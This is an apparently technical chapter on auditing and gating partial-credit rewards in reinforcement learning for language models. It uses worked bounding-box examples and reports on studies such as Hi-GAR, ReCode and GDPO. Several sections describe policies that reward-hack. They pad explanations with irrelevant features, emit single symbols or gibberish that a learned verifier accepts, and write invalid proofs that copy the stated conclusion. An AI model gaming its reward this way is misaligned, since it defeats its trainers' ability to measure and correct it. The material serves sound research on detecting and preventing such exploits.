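Fuzzing tests whether a checker accepts a bad output. With partial credit, nearly every output earns something, so it is more useful to test whether the reward ranks outputs correctly. Selection error measures this as the share of output pairs in which the reward scores the worse output higher. Only pairs that differ in exact quality are included, and a tied score counts as half an error.

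The eight outputs in the box table form 22 pairs that differ in IoU. The ungated reward ranks 6 of these pairs in the wrong order, because the reversed, flat and adjacent boxes each outscore both the box shifted by 80 and the box around the whole image. Its selection error is 6/22, or 0.27, and adding the gate reduces this to zero. These figures depend heavily on the choice of outputs, and half of those in the table have no overlap.

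IoU is the exact measure for boxes. Tasks with written explanations rarely have an exact measure, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* constructs a task that does. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request, such as an intern's attempt to email credentials to a public web address. The model sees the rules, the request and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and the number of previous violations. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can apply the rules to every possible request.

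This makes it possible to compute exactly which features explain a decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A decision can have several such reasons, and the program, called an *oracle*, lists them all.

Let $E$ be the set of features that an explanation cites, $m$ one of the minimal sufficient reasons, and $U$ the set of all features that appear in at least one of them. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that are relevant, and recall $Q$ is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers:

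$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

The exact reward is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $Q$, $2PQ/(P+Q)$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers use it as the measure of true faithfulness.

They then created seven flawed versions of this reward, each based on a shortcut or fault that a real verifier might have:

- The *outcome-only* reward checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores its reasons.
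- The *sufficiency* reward measures how far the cited features settle the decision.
- The *recall-only* reward uses $Q$ without $P$.
- The *noisy* reward randomly misreads which features the explanation cites.
- The *coarse* reward cannot tell related features apart.
- The *stale* reward works from a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
- The *judge* reward uses a language model to identify the cited features.

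Before training, the researchers audited the reward without a policy model. They used templates to generate explanations for 60 requests, so they knew which features each explanation cited. Some explanations gave a complete minimal reason, some gave only half of one, and some cited every feature. The rest stated only the decision, stated the wrong decision, or cited only irrelevant features.

The outcome-only reward had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations can state the same decision and so receive the same reward. The sufficiency reward had an error of 0.208 and the recall-only reward 0.132. Both undervalue precise explanations relative to padded ones.

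Padding works because neither reward has a term that falls when an explanation cites an irrelevant feature. If the cited features already determine the decision, adding more doesn't change that, and an extra feature can't reduce recall. A policy that hasn't learned which features matter can therefore cite all ten and earn the maximum score for its reasons under both rewards. In contrast, each irrelevant feature lowers precision under the exact reward.

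### Training on the flawed rewards

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each flawed reward. The exact reward also scored every rollout but did not affect training. Before this training, the model's true faithfulness was 0.731 on 96 requests whose rule sets were held out of training. The table compares the audit with the final results. Where it gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

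| Training reward | Selection error before training | True faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% misread | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
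| Judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a second audit, which used the rule sets from training. The range for the stale reward spans the results of removing different rules.

Training on the sufficiency reward led to reward hacking. In the first run, the sufficiency score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three were relevant. It earned a perfect sufficiency score but only 0.55 under the exact reward, because its precision was 3/8. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would not have revealed the padding.

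The recall-only reward led to the same behaviour. It ended at 0.974 while true faithfulness was 0.692, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. This suggests the problem was not specific to the sufficiency formula.

Under outcome-only training, by contrast, almost every rollout stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model received no training signal in 137 of 150 steps. Its true faithfulness ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

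Selection error alone would not have distinguished this failure from hacking, because it combines ties with inversions. A reward that gives every output the same score has a selection error of 0.5 and gives the policy no guidance. A reward that prefers the worse output in half of all pairs has the same selection error, but it can push the policy in the wrong direction. It therefore makes sense to report ties and inversions separately.

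The researchers also recorded whether each reward was on average above the exact reward (*optimistic*) or below it (*pessimistic*). The sufficiency and recall-only rewards were optimistic. Noise made the reward pessimistic. In these runs, noise could do as much damage as the sufficiency reward, but it didn't cause padding. Random misreadings waste some of the training signal but don't consistently favour one kind of bad explanation.

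A reward that is too high or too low overall does little harm if it ranks outputs nearly correctly, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change group-relative advantages. The stale reward ended 0.314 and 0.375 below true faithfulness in its two runs, but training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward. The judge initially scored too high, giving the model's explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected hacking, but the judge's selection error in the audit was only 0.090, and the trained model scored 0.865.

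### How far the audit can be trusted

On this first set of runs, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the damage from a flawed reward. They defined damage as the loss of true faithfulness compared with training on the exact reward:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of training steps with any signal, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 in the second audit and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula predicts damage of 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. But the researchers fitted the formula to these runs, and it predicted only about half of the damage from outcome-only training.

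Training on the sufficiency reward reduced true faithfulness by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs of a second implementation that used different software. Faithfulness fell in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. Optimistic rewards again did more damage for a given selection error, but both values of $\beta$ were much smaller. None of the explanations tested, including the number of trainable parameters and their numerical precision, accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore show that a reward is likely to encourage padding, but not how much harm will result.

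The damage also depended on the starting model. With a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency reward caused damage of 0.017, indistinguishable from zero. After longer initial fine-tuning, the damage rose to 0.087. A short trial with a weak model could therefore miss a loophole that a better model would exploit.

All of this evidence comes from models with about 4 billion parameters, trained with one basic recipe on one type of task. An attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory. The audit gave similar results on 14 rule sets adapted from publicly available ones, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only reward and 0.165 for the sufficiency reward. But training runs on these rules could not confirm the predicted damage. The minimal reasons contained only one or two features, and the untrained model already explained the decisions well, so most steps provided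 no signal.

Tests on the public rules revealed a weakness in the exact measure. Among the models trained on the artificial rules, the one that had learned to pad under the sufficiency reward had the highest average score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Its recall of 0.965 made up for its precision of 0.702. A designer who looked only at the combined score could have picked this model as the best, but would see the problem if precision and recall were reported separately.

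## Choosing what the gate checks

An audit like this produces a list of degenerate outputs that earn too much reward. The validity condition has to reject these and still accept genuine attempts. A gate is *wrongly open* if a degenerate output receives the shaped term, and *wrongly closed* if a useful output loses it. Ray calls the corresponding errors in a checker false positives and false negatives, and considers false positives closer to reward hacking because they earn a high reward without solving the task. But a wrongly closed gate also does harm by withholding useful feedback.

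### From parsing to correctness

The table lists five possible conditions, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| The gate opens if the output | It blocks | It lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | Free text, truncated answers | A box with reversed edges |
| Is well formed | Reversed and flat boxes, missing fields | A proper box in the wrong place |
| Has minimal contact with the target | Boxes that miss the object | A sliver along one edge of the object |
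| Runs | Programs that crash | A program that only prints "0" |
| Is correct | Wrong answers | Right answers with padded or faulty reasoning |

The order of the conditions is loose, because contact applies to boxes and running applies to programs. The conditions also require different information. The gate can check parsing and form from the output alone, so these checks can't establish whether a box is related to the target object. Checking contact or correctness requires the right answer or a substitute, such as a set of tests.

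**Parsing.** In *OPERA*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate objects in video frames. Their format check looks for a list after the model's reasoning and confirms that each entry has exactly four numbers, so the reversed box [400, 400, 600, 399] passes. Early prototypes of *CUA-Gym* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents that operate a computer, had an even weaker check. A language model writes the reward program for each task, and one type of program added 0.3 if a spreadsheet existed at the right path, so an empty file would have earned 0.3. The system now scans for such shortcuts and rejects reward programs that contain them.

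**Form.** A well-formed box has its left edge to the left of its right edge and its top edge above its bottom edge. For the eight boxes in the previous section, gating Hi-GAR's coordinate credit on this test alone would reduce the selection error from 0.27 to 0.09. The two remaining errors come from the box beside the target, which is well formed and still outscores two boxes that touch the target.

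Checking form is equally limited when the output is text. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions, requiring the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. In one response, the reasoning block contained only one sentence, which named ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment for a man's itchy, watery eyes. A structure check would have passed this response because both blocks were present, even though it contained no reasoning.

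To fix this, they penalize reasoning blocks that resemble stock phrases such as "the correct answer is," as well as outputs with too much text before the reasoning block. They report better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking. However, the first penalty compares reasoning blocks with a fixed list of phrases, so a policy might avoid it by using other filler.

**Running.** Code that runs without an error can still be wrong, as the Lua programs that printed "0" show. A stricter gate would require the program to pass its tests, but tests can also miss mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one of them, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, and the extended tests had rejected the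 rest by mistake.

**Correctness.** Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, gated credit for good reasoning on a correct result. They trained models on multi-part mathematics problems whose last part usually asks for a proof. A language model judged whether the proof was correct and rated the quality of the reasoning, $p$, from 1 to 5. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4 \cdot \min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if the proof is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

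A correct proof with a rating of 2 earns 0.8, one with a rating of 4 or 5 earns 1, and an incorrect proof earns nothing however well it reads. The gate matters here because the problem states the conclusion, so a policy can write plausible but invalid steps and then copy the conclusion. When Tu and colleagues removed the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses had a reasoning score of at least 3.

The 7-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 45.65% with the gate and 39.13% without it. The difference is only three problems, 21 solved versus 18, because 105 of the dataset's 151 problems went into training and 46 remained for testing. I find the 34.2% more persuasive than the difference in accuracy, because it directly measures how often the reasoning score favours a wrong answer.

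Correctness is the strongest condition in the table, but it isn't necessarily the best, because it withholds all partial credit from wrong answers, which are the reason for having partial credit. The designer of a box reward usually wants a weaker condition that still stops invalid outputs from earning reward.

### Hi-GAR's overlap gate

Zhu and colleagues chose minimal contact. Their gate opens if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.01 with the target:

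$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{IoU}} + g\,(0.5\,R_{\text{coord}} + 2\,R_{\text{bonus}}), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if IoU} > 0.01 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bonus starts at an IoU of 0.5, so a box that fails the gate would earn no bonus even without the gate. The gate can therefore change only the coordinate term, which is worth at most 0.5 out of a maximum reward of 9.

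Zhu and colleagues trained the model with and without the gate and tested it on RefCOCO, a standard dataset of images with descriptions of objects in them. In the table, mIoU is the average IoU, and precision at 0.5 or 0.95 is the percentage of boxes that reach that IoU.

| Training | mIoU | Precision at 0.5 | Precision at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.4 | 79.0 | 31.7 |
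| Then GRPO with IoU alone | 76.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Then GRPO with Hi-GAR, no gate | 80.4 | 91.9 | 31.3 |
| Then GRPO with Hi-GAR and gate | 84.3 | 93.1 | 33.4 |

The gate added 3.9 points of mIoU and 2.1 points of precision at 0.95. Without it, precision at 0.95 was slightly lower with the full reward than after supervised fine-tuning.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why such a small term matters this much. Suppose the description refers to one zebra in a row of zebras, and all 16 rollouts in a group are well formatted but miss it. One rollout draws a box around the neighbouring zebra, which has the same top and bottom edges, and the others match no edge. Without the gate, that rollout earns 0.25 more than the rest, and its advantage is +3.87, the same as if it were the only perfect box among 15 equal failures. With the gate, all 16 rollouts tie and the model learns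 nothing from the group, which is better than learning to select the wrong zebra.

This can't easily account for the whole gain, though, because precision at 0.5 rose by only 1.2 points. Even if each additional box had gone from no overlap to a perfect match, together they would account for 1.2 of the 3.9 points of mIoU. The rest probably came from tighter boxes on objects the model was already finding, and those boxes pass the gate with or without the improvement. Better updates on the failures may have helped tighten them indirectly, or some of the difference may be chance. Zhu and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

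The ablation also included only one threshold, 0.01, so it supports having this gate over having none but doesn't show that 0.01 is a good value.

### A sliver that passes and a near miss that fails

The threshold of 0.01 is easy to satisfy. With the same target, [400, 400, 600, 600], the policy can move the bottom edge of the reversed box down from 399 to 403. The resulting box, [400, 400, 600, 403], is 200 units wide and 3 units tall. It lies entirely inside the target, so its IoU is 600 / 40,000 = 0.015, which passes the gate. It earns 0.5 for format, 0.015 for overlap and 0.375 for three exact coordinates, for a total of 0.89.

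The sliver's reward is higher than the 0.72 for the right-sized box that is 80 units off on both axes. The gate stops the reversed box from outscoring that better box, but the sliver, which is nearly as useless as the reversed box, still outscores it. The sliver also earns slightly more than the reversed box did without a gate, and it outscores every right-sized box that is off by 51 units or more on both axes.

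The gate's selection error of zero in the previous section was therefore partly luck, because the eight boxes didn't include a sliver. Designers who add a gate should repeat the audit with outputs that only just pass it.

A tiny target produces the opposite error. Suppose the target is [500, 500, 502, 502] and the policy returns [502, 502, 504, 504]. Every coordinate is off by 2 units, within the tightest tolerance, so the coordinate score is perfect. But the two boxes touch only at a corner, so their IoU is zero. Without a gate, this box earns 0.5 for format and 0.5 for its coordinates. The gate reduces the total from 1.0 to 0.5, which is what a box on the other side of the image would earn.

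Whether this is an error depends on the task. If a robot has to grip the object, a box that doesn't touch it may be worthless. If a doctor will look at the marked spot on a scan, a box that is off by 0.2% of the image's width is nearly as good as an exact one.

We can learn little about this error from Zhu and colleagues' results, because their test data contain few small objects. Only 375 of 30,969 examples have a target that covers less than 5% of the image. The 200 by 200 target in the running example covers 4%, so it would count as small, and the 2 by 2 target has one ten-thousandth of that area.

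### Raising, scaling or replacing the threshold

A higher threshold would stop the thinnest slivers. At 0.1, the box would have to be at least 21 units tall to pass. But that box, with an IoU of 0.105, still earns 0.98, more than the honest box with twice the overlap. At 0.25, the smallest passing box of this kind is 51 units tall and earns 1.13, more than the 0.82 earned by a box that is 60 units off on both axes and has a higher IoU of 0.32.

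The inversions persist because the coordinate term favours boxes with exact edges, and IoU favours boxes with a large overlap. No threshold resolves that disagreement, but a higher one limits how bad the favoured box can be, and a box that covers a quarter of the object is at least of some use.

The price is that more honest attempts fail, and small targets suffer most. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives a formula for a box of the right size that is off by a distance $\delta$ along one axis. If the target has width $w$ in that direction,

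$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - |\delta|}{w + |\delta|}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{IoU} \ge \eta \quad \text{if and only if} \quad |\delta| \le w\,\frac{1-\eta}{1+\eta}$$

With a threshold $\eta$ of 0.01, the box can be off by 98% of the target's width, compared with a third at a threshold of 0.5. A third is about 67 units for a target 200 units wide, but less than 7 for a target 20 units wide, and a policy that is still learning may rarely get that close.

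Ni and colleagues measured how much a badly chosen threshold can cost. Their reward had a weight of 0.8 on finding the right boxes and 0.2 on format, and a box counted as right only if its IoU reached a set value. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with three values and scored the resulting object masks from 0 to 100:

- **0.5** gave the best score, 53.3.
- **0.3** gave 26.7. The training reward climbed to about 0.75, but the model had learned to draw oversized boxes, which were good enough to count as matches.
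- **0.7** gave 21.0. The reward stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps. That is what an output earns for format alone, so the model was almost never finding a box that counted.

The model scored 37.9 without any of this training, so training with either of the other thresholds lowered its score. The results don't carry over directly to Hi-GAR. This threshold decided all the credit for location, whereas Hi-GAR rewards IoU separately and gates only the extra terms, so a poor threshold should do less damage there. Still, I would not assume an untested value is safe. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) describes the same problem with small lesions in medical images, where a fixed threshold of 0.5 can leave every rollout in a group with a reward of zero.

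**Scaling the threshold.** A designer could require more overlap for large targets than for small ones. *PerioDet* (2025), which detects small lesions in dental X-rays, adjusts an IoU threshold to the object's area in this way. It uses the threshold to choose training examples for a detector trained without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how such a gate would affect a policy. Scaling would help with small targets that the policy partly covers, but not with the near miss at the corner, because an IoU of zero fails every positive threshold.

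**Measuring distance.** Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *DifferAD-R1*, who trained a model to find small defects in industrial products, kept giving credit when the boxes didn't overlap. If the IoU is below a threshold, their reward adds a score for the distance between the two centres and one for how well the areas match:

$$s_{\text{centre}} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{distance between centres}}{\text{longer of the two diagonals}}\right), \qquad s_{\text{scale}} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{|A_{\text{pred}} - A_{\text{true}}|}{A_{\text{true}}}\right)$$

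This works less well for the tiny target than it appears to. The centres of the two boxes are 2.83 units apart, which equals the diagonal of each box, so the centre score is zero. The near miss gets credit only for its size, and a box of that size anywhere else in the image would get the same credit. (Wang and colleagues replace any diagonal shorter than 1 unit with 1, which doesn't affect this example.) Because the formula measures distance relative to the boxes, it becomes stricter as the target shrinks, just as IoU does. A gate needs some tolerance in absolute units to accept the near miss.

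One could combine these ideas in a gate with two conditions. The centres must be no further apart than 5 units or half the target's diagonal, whichever is larger, and the predicted area must be between half and twice the target's area. The table compares this gate with some simpler ones.

| Output | Four numbers | Well formed | IoU > 0.01 | IoU > 0.1 | Centre and area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed box | open | closed | closed | closed | closed |
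| Sliver, 3 units tall | open | open | open | closed | closed |
| Box beside the target | open | open | closed | closed | closed |
| Honest box, 80 units off | open | open | open | open | open |
| Near miss of the tiny target | open | open | closed | closed | open |

Only the last gate treats all five boxes the way a designer who values near misses would want. It also handles slivers in general, because a box with three exact edges and at least half the target's area has an IoU of at least 0.5. But these limits were chosen to fit the five boxes, so a designer would have to test them on real outputs, including long, thin objects. The designer would also have two more settings to get wrong.

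### Rules and learned verifiers

For boxes, a few lines of arithmetic can check any of these conditions exactly. Correctness is harder to check in other tasks, even in mathematics, where "3 hours" and "180 minutes" may be the same answer. A designer can write rules for comparing answers or have a language model compare them.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. A gate built on these rules would almost never pass a wrong answer, but it would block about one correct answer in seven.

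To recover the rejected answers, Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck everything the rules rejected. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Its accuracy averaged 57.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the reward came from the rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer with the added model check.

They next fine-tuned the small verifier to judge answers more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. However, using the fine-tuned verifier in training gave worse results than using the original. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o, an independent judge, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the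 verifier accepted. The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the result with the rules alone.

These verifiers decided the reward for the final answer, but the same errors would occur if they controlled a gate. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from another comparison, on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose each controls a gate on a shaped term worth 0.5, and every answer would otherwise earn the full term. With the rule-based checker, correct answers would earn 0.448 on average and wrong ones nothing. With the language-model verifier, correct answers would average 0.419 and wrong ones 0.168.

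Random errors, like those of the noisy reward in the previous section, would weaken the signal without favouring one kind of wrong answer. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a policy finds a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, it receives the full 0.5 every time, which is more than a correct answer earns on average. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

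*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer. It then halved this range and placed it all on one side of the right answer. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the policy could now drift in a consistent direction.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the starting model already exploited the verifier in 56.2% of its test outputs. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of outputs the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct outputs fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

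By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained code models on the faulty MBPP tests, and the models still improved. Some wrong programs passed the tests, but the amount of reward they received stayed flat, and the models didn't learn to write more of them.

A designer who needs a learned check can reduce the risk by choosing one that is harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues attacked several verifiers with meaningless answers, misleading openings and similar tricks. Their fine-tuned verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, accepted between 10.6% and 35.0% of the bad answers in the six categories of attack they highlight. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1%. When they used xVerify-3B in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

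A verifier can also be unsafe even if the policy doesn't exploit it during one training run. The small verifier that Huang and colleagues had not fine-tuned accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, but the policy never exploited this. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the loophole. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

Combining a rule with a learned check doesn't remove this weakness if either one can open the gate. Huang and colleagues' combined verifier works this way, so any wrong answer that the language model accepts still gets through. Requiring both to accept an answer would preserve the rule's precision, but the gate would then reject every correct answer that either one fails to recognise.

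The same concern applies to the mathematics gate in *H²R*, since a language model decides whether each proof is correct, and a policy can exploit a learned judge. Tu and colleagues checked their results with two other judge models, which ranked the main training conditions in the same order. That makes the results more credible, but a policy might still learn to fool the judge during longer training. An invalid proof that fooled the judge would pass the gate and earn at least 0.7, even with the lowest reasoning score.

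## Choosing how the gate enters the reward

A gate in the reward formula can switch the shaped term on and off, compare another reward with a threshold, or scale the shaped term gradually. The advantages that GRPO computes from the rewards help show how these forms differ and why a smaller weight on the shaped term can't replace the gate.

### Why a smaller weight is not enough

Suppose four rollouts earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.505 and their standard deviation is 0.0087, so the last rollout gets an advantage of 0.015 / 0.0087 = +1.73 and the others get −0.58. As with the press-release records, a smaller gap doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. A last reward of 0.5002 would give the same advantages. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it only matters when the gap is about as tiny.)

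Hi-GAR without its gate would produce these rewards if its designers cut the coordinate weight from 0.5 to 0.027. Three boxes miss the target and match none of its edges. The fourth, the reversed box, matches three edges and earns 0.027 × 0.75 = 0.02 for them. Even with the weight cut by about 95%, the reversed box gets the highest advantage possible in a group of four.

Small rewards for failed attempts have the same problem. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast code, rewards speed only in correct programs. It gives failed programs a small reward for how far they got: −0.05 if there is no program to extract, 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. A program that only prints "0" therefore earns 0.10. If the other three programs in its group don't compile, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a correct program would get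 in a group with three equally rewarded failures.

The weight does matter when the rollouts also differ in other ways. The table shows scores for four boxes against the target [400, 400, 600, 600], with and without Hi-GAR's overlap gate.

| Box | Reward, no gate | Advantage | Reward, gated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.875 | +1.01 | 0.50 | −0.96 |
| Shifted by 80 on both axes | 0.72 | −0.07 | 0.72 | +0.59 |
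| Shifted by 60 on both axes | 0.82 | +0.66 | 0.82 | +1.34 |
| No overlap, no matching edge | 0.50 | −1.60 | 0.50 | −0.96 |

Without the gate, the trainer reinforces the reversed box most and slightly suppresses an honest box that covers part of the target. With the gate, it reinforces both honest boxes and suppresses the other two equally.

In this group, a coordinate weight below 0.29 would also rank the reversed box below both honest ones. At a weight of 0.1, the reversed box's advantage would be −0.63. This works only because the honest boxes earn some reward for overlap. If every box misses, the coordinate term alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight. A smaller weight also reduces the credit good boxes earn for accurate edges, while the gate leaves that credit intact.

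Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 29.3%, close to the 30.2% with standard GRPO, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0%. The division amplifies small useful rewards as well as small loopholes, and one possible reason for the drop is that the format reward has a range of 1, compared with 6 for the correctness reward.

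### Hard gates

Hi-GAR's gate is a hard gate on minimal contact. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a hard gate on correctness to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model. They first called the method Posterior-GRPO and later Consistency-Gated GRPO. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test. $R_{\text{proc}}$, between 0 and 1, is a reward model's score for the reasoning that precedes the program. The gate, $\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]$, is a factor that equals 1 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. To train the reward model, the researchers had a larger language model write improved and degraded versions of the same reasoning, for example by removing redundant steps or inserting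 a factual error.

This reward needs a gate because of groups in which every program is wrong. If four wrong programs have reasoning scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73 without the gate. With the gate, all four earn 1 and the group provides no signal. Without it, the policy learns to write whatever reasoning the reward model scores highly on the problems it can't solve. Fan and colleagues report that the ungated sum lets the policy inflate its reasoning scores without writing more correct code. An audit for inversions would miss this problem, because even without the gate a correct program in the right format earns at least 2 and a wrong one earns at most 2.

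The gated term also helps when every program in a group is correct. With test results and format alone, these programs would earn the same reward, but the reasoning scores can separate them. The model averaged 50.4% across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO on tests and format, and 58.5% after GRPO with the gated term. This comparison shows the benefit of adding gated credit for reasoning, but not how much of that benefit comes from the gate.

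Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the reward model's mistakes in these all-correct groups. The reward model identified the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 manually checked pairs, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. The gate limits the harm from these mistakes, because the trainer reinforces reasoning only in programs that pass the tests.

A hard gate can also check something other than correctness. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models at Apple to describe images. One of their rewards measures how clear, fluent and coherent a caption is, and it counts only if the caption's length is within set limits relative to a reference caption:

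$$\tilde{R}_{\text{ling}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{ling}} & \text{if } \tau_l \le \ell_{\text{pred}} / \ell_{\text{ref}} \le \tau_u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the two lengths in tokens, and $\tau_l$ and $\tau_u$ are the limits. The gate needs both limits because the other two rewards measure precision and recall, and a policy can raise recall by writing more and precision by writing less. Ye and colleagues rejected a penalty proportional to length because it would push captions towards the reference length too early in training. With the gate, length doesn't affect the reward between the limits. The disadvantage is that a caption one token over the upper limit loses the whole term, just like a caption ten times too long.

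### Thresholds on another reward

The condition can also come from a score that is already part of the reward. Liu and colleagues describe this as conditioning an easy reward on a harder one, which has to reach a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{hard}} \ge t] \cdot r_{\text{easy}}$$

Hi-GAR's gate has almost the same form, with IoU as the harder reward and a threshold $t$ of 0.01. *ReCode*'s gate does too, with the test result as the harder reward and a threshold of 1.

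Liu and colleagues compared this form with a smaller weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Any model can write a short response, so the length reward is much easier to earn. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell.

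They first lowered the weight of the length reward. On AIME, a mathematics competition, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by less than half a percentage point under GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. They then restored the full weight but gave the length reward only to correct answers.

The table shows results for this gate with GRPO and with GDPO, the paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately. The last column is the mean over the five benchmarks reported.

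| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length reward for all | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length reward if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward for all | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length reward if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GRPO, the gate recovered 3.1 points on AIME but lost about as much on the other benchmarks combined. With GDPO, it added 4.6 points on AIME and 1.4 on average. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, but the set has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is less than one and a half problems. The gate also made many more responses overlong, which is expected because wrong answers no longer earn reward for being short.

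The gate did make the weight more useful. Once only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses under both methods. A designer can therefore set the priority between two rewards with the gate, then make finer adjustments with the weight.

#### What separate normalisation changes

GDPO first computes an advantage for each reward, then adds these advantages using the designer's weights:

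$$A_i = w_1 \frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n \frac{r_{n,i} - \text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{std}(r_n)}$$

Each reward's mean and standard deviation are computed within the group. In a group of two where one rollout earns nothing, the other's advantage is +0.71 if it earns one of two rewards and +1.41 if it earns both, instead of +0.71 in both cases. A final step rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

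GDPO applies the weights after the division, so they no longer cancel when only one reward varies. In the group with one reversed box and three complete misses, a coordinate weight of 0.027 would give the reversed box an advantage of 0.05 before the batch rescaling, instead of 1.73. A small weight therefore reduces the harm, but the trainer still reinforces the wrong box.

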